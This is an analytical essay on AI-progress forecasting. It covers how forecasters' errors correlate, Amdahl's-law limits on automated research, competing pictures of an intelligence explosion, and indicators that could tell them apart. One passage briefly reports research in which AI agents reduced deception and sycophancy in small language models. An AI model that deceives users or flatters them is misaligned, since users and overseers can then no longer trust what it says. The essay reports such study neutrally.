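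The moderating effect has not replicated. The entry for *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* in FORRT's public database of replications lists two attempts, both of which failed. In 2021, Crawford and Ruscio repeated the main experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and another of the experiments with 343. People again felt that they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but none of the key effects was statistically significant. *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) found that people who had articulated their understanding held more extreme positions, the opposite of the original result. Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo tested a related idea, that such humility about one's own understanding might weaken prejudice against people with different views. The first experiment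 in their *I Know That I Know Nothing*, with 296 people, did not support it.

Explaining a mechanism may therefore make people humbler without changing their position. Policy preferences differ from forecasts, though, and nobody seems to have run the experiment on AI dates. Even if humility did affect forecasts, it might not bring early and late dates closer together. Cotra pointed out that when the question is whether AI will take more or less than four years, almost any doubt favors a longer time, because there is so little room below four years. Erdil's doubts about his own reasoning were a large part of why his date was so late.

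### When agreement is a bad sign

Robert Aumann gave a theoretical reason to expect reasonable people to agree. He proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same prior beliefs, and have common knowledge of one another's current probabilities and rationality, must hold the same probabilities. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. The skeptics and the concerned group clearly started from different priors.

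Agreement also carries less information when people reach it by copying one another. Suppose that each of $n$ forecasters has a typical error of $e$ years, and that any two errors have a correlation of $c$. The typical error of their average is

$$e\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{n}}$$

The typical spread of their dates around that average is $e\sqrt{1-c}$. For ten forecasters, discussion could have these effects:

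| | One forecaster's error | Correlation | Spread of dates | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 10 years | 0 | 10 years | 3.2 years |
| They copy one another | 10 years | 0.8 | 4.5 years | 9.1 years |
| They also halve their errors | 5 years | 0.8 | 2.2 years | 4.5 years |

In the last row, each forecaster is more accurate and the dates are close together, but the average is less accurate than before the discussion. Real forecasters already share some errors, so discussion harms their average less. If the correlation between errors had been 0.5 from the start, the average would have been off by 7.4 years before the discussion, and the discussion in the last row would have improved it.

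Deference is one way for errors to spread. In the risk study, each camp's most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the skeptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a change of mind among trusted peers would signal surprising news. Relying on peers in this way is reasonable as long as somebody in the group is looking at the news directly. If everyone waits for the others, the group can hold a view long after the evidence has turned against it, or its members can all change their minds together because one of them made a mistake.

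In 2025 Cotra wrote, with unusual openness, that she now deferred heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, because they understood the arguments and used AI agents far more than she did. She still found the agents useless for herself, which she counted as some evidence for later dates. Deferring may well have improved her forecast, but anyone who treats her date and the engineers' as separate opinions counts some of the same evidence twice.

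The mistaken prediction about new science shows that even opponents can share an error. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued with the *AI 2027* authors for months, so their agreement looked like strong evidence, but both sides underestimated how soon AI would make discoveries on its own. The AI Futures Project's authors, who now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, may also share an error. They changed their forecasts after reading the same METR report, so if METR has overestimated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, all their dates will be too early.

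## Which observations can tell the mechanisms apart

Forecasters with opposite models can agree about everything that has happened so far and about most of what will happen next. Suppose two people are tracking how much AI speeds up research. At the start AI makes research 10% faster, and that gain is doubling every six months. One person expects the doubling to continue. The other thinks a quarter of the work will always need people, which by Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of 4, and expects the gain to follow a logistic curve toward that limit.

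| Month | Speed of research, no limit | Speed of research, limit of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 12 | 1.40 | 1.36 |
| 18 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| 24 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 36 | 7.4 | 3.1 |

METR estimated the acceleration at Anthropic at about 2x but would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x, so the estimate could be off by a factor of roughly 1.5 in either direction. A measurement that rough couldn't distinguish these two models during the first two years. It could at month 30, but if the doubling has continued, research is by then going four times as fast, and seven times as fast half a year later.

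The person who expected a limit could also keep the model and change a parameter. If only a tenth of the work needs people, the limit is 10 and the curve gives 3.4 at month 30, which is close enough to 4.2 that a rough measurement could fit both.

### Four pictures of automated research

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on AI that does AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants easily talked past one another because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed. Both sides of the *AI 2027* dispute were involved. Thomas Larsen helped write the workshop report, and Sayash Kapoor took part in the discussions. The report describes four ways automation might proceed.

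In the *explosion* picture, AI takes over a growing share of AI research, and each improvement helps it take over more. It might raise research productivity by 20% at first, and later multiply it by 10, then 100, then 1,000. Some tasks are hard to automate at first, but faster progress soon overcomes the difficulty.

In the *fizzle* picture, AI also takes over more and more of the work, but the research yields too little improvement to keep the process going, and AI's abilities level off. The growth equation with $\lambda/\beta$ below 1 behaves similarly, except that software keeps improving slowly.

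In the *fixed bottleneck* picture, which Toner and colleagues name after Amdahl's law, AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people still devise research programs or operate data centers. In the *expanding pie* picture, AI takes over the tasks people do today, but further progress then turns out to need something new that AI can't yet do.

| Picture | Early on | Later | People's part in the end |
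|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does more of the research, which goes somewhat faster | The speed-up keeps growing | Almost none |
| Fizzle | Much the same | Automation continues, but abilities level off | Shrinking |
| Fixed bottleneck | Much the same, in some kinds of work | The speed-up levels off | Large, in the tasks AI never learned |
| Expanding pie | Much the same | Progress may be very fast | Large, in tasks that keep changing |

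An observer needs at least two measurements to tell the mechanisms apart, because very fast progress fits both an explosion and an expanding pie, and a high degree of automation fits both an explosion and a fizzle.

### Why new data may not settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues conclude that it will be hard to tell in advance from evidence whether AI will progress rapidly to superintelligence or rise more slowly and level off, partly because the two paths look alike early on. In 2026 the newsletter Second Thoughts went further, claiming that the explosive view and more cautious ones would not diverge before strong AGI. Eli Lifland objected in the comments that plenty of evidence would come before then, though he worried that it would not change people's minds because it would take care to interpret. The newsletter's author changed the wording to "do not diverge much". That seems about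 right for benchmark scores and everyday errands, about which Lifland's group and its critics made several of the same predictions, but less so for measurements of the research process itself.

People who expect fast progress can also treat any visible bottleneck as temporary. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI's trouble with a mouse and keyboard, which one observer takes as a sign of limited general intelligence and another blames on poor software tools. If the tools are to blame, the same model should do much better with good tools and no further training. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 come close to testing this. The model scored 100% on the adapted setup, so the difference in setup could account for all the points it lost on the standard one. In that case, blaming the tools was justified, although a skeptic could count adapting the setup as one of the tasks that still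 need people.

People who expect slow progress can also explain away AI's successes. They can say that the tasks AI has automated are unusually easy to define and check, and that progress will stall as those tasks run out. If they are right, AI should improve much more slowly on ordinary work, and the gap between the two kinds of task should widen. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives rough figures for programming. AI's time horizon on tasks that are easy and cheap to check was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while the author had expected it to be 4 times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it was a half to a third as long as on METR's.

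The skeptics were therefore right about the gap, and the author had badly underestimated it. But the gap on company tasks did not seem to be growing quickly. With time horizons doubling every four months, a gap of a factor of 2 or 3 amounts to a delay of four to six months, which is far too short to justify forecasts that are decades later. Work at hospitals or law firms may lag by much more than work at AI companies.

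Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This finding is consistent with both sides' views, since bottlenecks that nobody has seen may not exist or may not have begun to matter.

The larger the overall speed-up, the smaller any hidden bottleneck can be. By Amdahl's law, a twofold speed-up means that the tasks that did not speed up took at most 50% of the original time, and a tenfold speed-up means they took at most 10%, even if nobody knows which tasks those are.

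Thomas Kwa of METR applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's code. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, they could at most double the time they spend on other work, so they could use at most twice as much code. The eightfold increase at Anthropic is hard to explain under these assumptions unless most of the extra code is of little use. One reader described a similar case, in which a team could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

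So each excuse has consequences that people can check. The overlap in the first table is a harder problem because it would remain even if nobody made excuses.

### Putting predictions on record

Forecasters have less room to explain away a result if they state their odds beforehand. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will have at least tripled the pace of research by the end of 2027, and another gives 10%. If it happens, someone who thought the two forecasters' models equally likely should now favor the faster one by 7 to 1, or about 88%. If it doesn't, that person's confidence in the faster model should fall from 50% to 25%. The forecaster who gave 10% can still say after a tripling that AI automated only the easy tasks, but that possibility was known in advance, so the 10% should already have allowed for it.

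The AI Futures Project had published its probabilities, so Lifland and colleagues could see in November that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now inferred. Without those figures, they could have pointed to the title of *AI 2027* and described the news as roughly what they had always expected.

People can still disagree about whether a threshold written in advance has been crossed. Cotra describes the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy. It requires that the company observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI be a plausible cause. She thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review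 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold. These readings differ by months, far less than the decades that can separate people arguing without a threshold.

Toner and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about excuses but right about overlap. If two people give the same odds to everything that could happen next year, recording those odds won't help tell their proposed mechanisms apart.

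### Whether the speed-up keeps growing

Toner and colleagues mark only three indicators as both easy to collect now and especially valuable: the pace of AI research, the length of task AI can complete, and the impressions of researchers at AI companies. The trend in the pace of research matters more than its level. Lifland and colleagues fitted their model to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, so the gain above normal speed grew 3.5-fold in six months. If the gain grows 3.5-fold again in the next six months, the speed-up will be about 3.5 in May 2027. A speed-up near 2 would fit the fixed bottleneck picture better.

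Two points are a poor basis for a trend, especially these two. Lorica notes that METR's estimates of the total acceleration ran from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks. Forecasters might learn more from repeating the measurement by the same method in 2027 than from refining the 2026 figure, since some of the errors would be the same both times and partly cancel.

To tell an explosion from a fizzle, observers also need to know how much research labor it takes to speed up AI progress. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace takes about 10 times as much labor. If AI multiplied research labor by 30 next year but models improved no faster than they do now, that would look like a fizzle.

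But the labor boost is hard to measure. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, its framing and people's known difficulty in answering such questions accurately. The AI Futures Project replies, in effect, that a steady bias would not produce a rising trend. Anthropic's staff put their coding uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and at 4 in April 2026. But the September figure is a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the April figure is a geometric mean from an internal survey. Part of the rise could come from comparing different people and different averages.

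### The scores of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains enough dated numbers for its authors to compare it with what happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates how fast each quantity moved as a percentage of its pace in the scenario. In February 2026 the overall figure was about 65%, but the figure for the speed-up of AI research was only 17%.

The 17% figure makes the prediction look worse than it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario had research speed rising from 1.10 to 1.20, but the authors later decide that it rose from 1.02 to 1.12. The rise is as large as predicted, but measured from the original starting point, research speed has gone only from 1.10 to 1.12, a fifth of the predicted distance. Daniel Kokotajlo gave this explanation in a comment on Second Thoughts, saying that the slope was similar to what the authors expected but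 the whole line was lower. Lifland added that nobody could observe the speed-up directly, so the figure was an educated guess.

By August the AI Futures Project estimated the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. Company revenue had passed the scenario's projection, but the research speed-up was still far behind the other measures, largely because of the same lower starting point. In the scenario, China's government also consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of that.

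Three months later, the measure that had lagged furthest behind *AI 2027* was ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a speed-up of 1.7 puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large reversal probably reflects better information as well as faster research, since METR had seen internal data and the earlier guesses were made without it.

Until November, the scores fit the view that self-improvement may not matter much. AI's abilities had stayed fairly close to schedule with little help from AIs doing research, so more chips and more human effort seemed enough to explain the progress. The new estimate fits the explosion and expanding pie pictures better than an early bottleneck. Tadepalli replies that the acceleration may have come from an ordinary input, more computing power for experiments.

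*AI 2027* describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027, when AI suddenly goes from good benchmark results to doing most office work. A reader of Second Thoughts objected to drawing comfort from any of these scores, because the world could closely match the ordinary part without the leap ever happening. The score for the speed-up of research bears most directly on the leap, but it is also the least certain.

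### Which tasks still need people

The share of research tasks that people still do would distinguish an explosion from an expanding pie, but only if observers count new tasks as they appear. Suppose a laboratory lists 100 tasks in 2025, and by 2027 AI does 90 of them. People's share of that list has fallen to 10%. But if the research now also needs 40 new tasks, 30 of which only people can do, then people do 40 of the 140 tasks, or 29%.

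In an explosion, both percentages fall toward zero. With a fixed bottleneck, the share of the old list that people still do stops falling at some point. With an expanding pie, people stop doing the tasks on the old list but keep getting new ones. One extrapolation by Lifland and colleagues extends Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated the company's research tasks, and reaches full automation in late 2027. On a fixed list of tasks, such a line would reach 100% with an expanding pie as well as in an explosion.

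Counting tasks also gives a five-minute chore the same weight as a year's research plan. Toner and colleagues suggest measures that avoid this: how often people have to review or correct AI's work, what fraction of improvements AI would deserve first authorship for, and how a company divides its computing power between experiments designed by people and by AI. The last seems the most informative, because a company that gives scarce chips to AI's ideas is risking its own money on AI's judgment. Hiring is a slower sign, since a company could sideline its researchers well before it stopped employing them.

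### Research without a clear measure of success

Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder that runs from engineering, through running experiments and having ideas, to setting a direction for others. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for having ideas or setting direction, so they proposed measuring how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs instead. This works only if the rungs are evenly spaced.

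Two results from August 2026 involve more advanced work, and they support opposite conclusions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable kinds of bad behavior in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

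Baig, Joren and Benton tested judgment without such a measure in *TASTE*. They gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

With 92 pairs, a model that guesses at random will typically score within about 5 points of 50%. The 60% was the highest of several scores, so luck may have raised it. The newer models may therefore be no worse than the older ones. But the gap between 60% and 77% is too large to be luck, and scores on this test have not visibly improved despite a year of rapid progress elsewhere.

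AI can be good at finding methods and poor at judging proposals because a measure of success lets it replace judgment with trial and error. If each idea has a 5% chance of working, an agent that tries 50 and keeps the best has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works. Without a way to test them, an agent that can't tell good ideas from bad would pick a working one 5% of the time. Trial and error takes little compute on small models. At the scale of a leading company's largest training runs, 50 attempts could require more chips than the company has, and judgment about what to try would matter far more.

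Someone who expects an explosion will stress that the agents beat experts at the part of research that was supposed to be hard, and that developers can make more and more problems measurable. They can also point to P-Zero, where Claude Opus 5 matched experts' research taste on checkable tasks. They would see TASTE as a small test with noisy labels, since even people match the labels only about three quarters of the time.

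Someone who expects a fixed bottleneck will reply that a person had to choose the ten failures and decide how to measure them. On this view, *TASTE* shows the ability that AI lacks, while the P-Zero result involves a kind of task that nobody doubted AI could do. Both results fit well with the expanding pie picture, in which AI takes over the search for methods and people move on to deciding which problems are worth solving.

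Running a larger version of TASTE on every new generation of models would show whether judgment improves at all. An even more informative test would be to give AI agents a problem with no score attached and a fixed amount of computing to spend on it, then have experts rate the results without knowing whether people or AI produced them.

### Wages, adoption and patents

Economic data can test the mechanisms outside the laboratory. In a May 2026 article in AI Frontiers, Anton Shenk traced differences between growth forecasts to three disputed questions and proposed public statistics relevant to each.

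| Question | Sign of fast change | Sign of slow change |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI do work that is hard to define and check? | Wage gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining could explain | Copywriters' wages fall while those of nurses, teachers and tradespeople hold up |
| Do institutions hold AI back? | Adoption speeds up in regulated fields such as health care | Adoption levels off where licensing and liability apply |
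| Can AI automate discovery? | More patents per research dollar, more successful clinical trials | Research productivity keeps declining |

Shenk thought the skeptics were "winning on points" in May. Wage gaps weren't shrinking, adoption was below 10% in most sectors, and scientific productivity hadn't picked up. Overall adoption has since reached a quarter of American establishments, but that figure doesn't show whether the growth came from hospitals or from software firms.

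Each sign also has a second explanation. If copywriters retrain as teaching assistants, the extra supply could hold down wages in schools even if AI does no teaching, and it would be hard to tell how much of a narrower gap is due to retraining. Adoption in hospitals could level off because of liability rules or because the AI isn't reliable enough.

The figures on discovery are incomplete. A patent count would have missed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the new algorithm for 3-SAT, which are among the clearest signs so far that AI can produce ideas. A skeptic would answer that results are easiest to check in mathematics, and that patents and drug trials are a fair test because they depend on slower kinds of evidence.

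These indicators would also come late. Toner and colleagues warn that research could speed up enormously inside an AI company with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside it. Wages could then still be flat in 2027 even if an explosion were already under way, so flat wages would give people who forecast early capabilities no reason to change their dates.

For earlier evidence on whether ability at AI research carries over to other fields, the workshop report suggests tracking *sample efficiency* (how little data an AI needs to learn a new task), the practical value of training in simulation, and the success of robots that collect data. If an AI company's next model could learn an unfamiliar trade from a tenth of the examples the last one needed, people who expect a long wait for outside data would have reason to move their dates earlier, even before any wage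 or patent figures changed.
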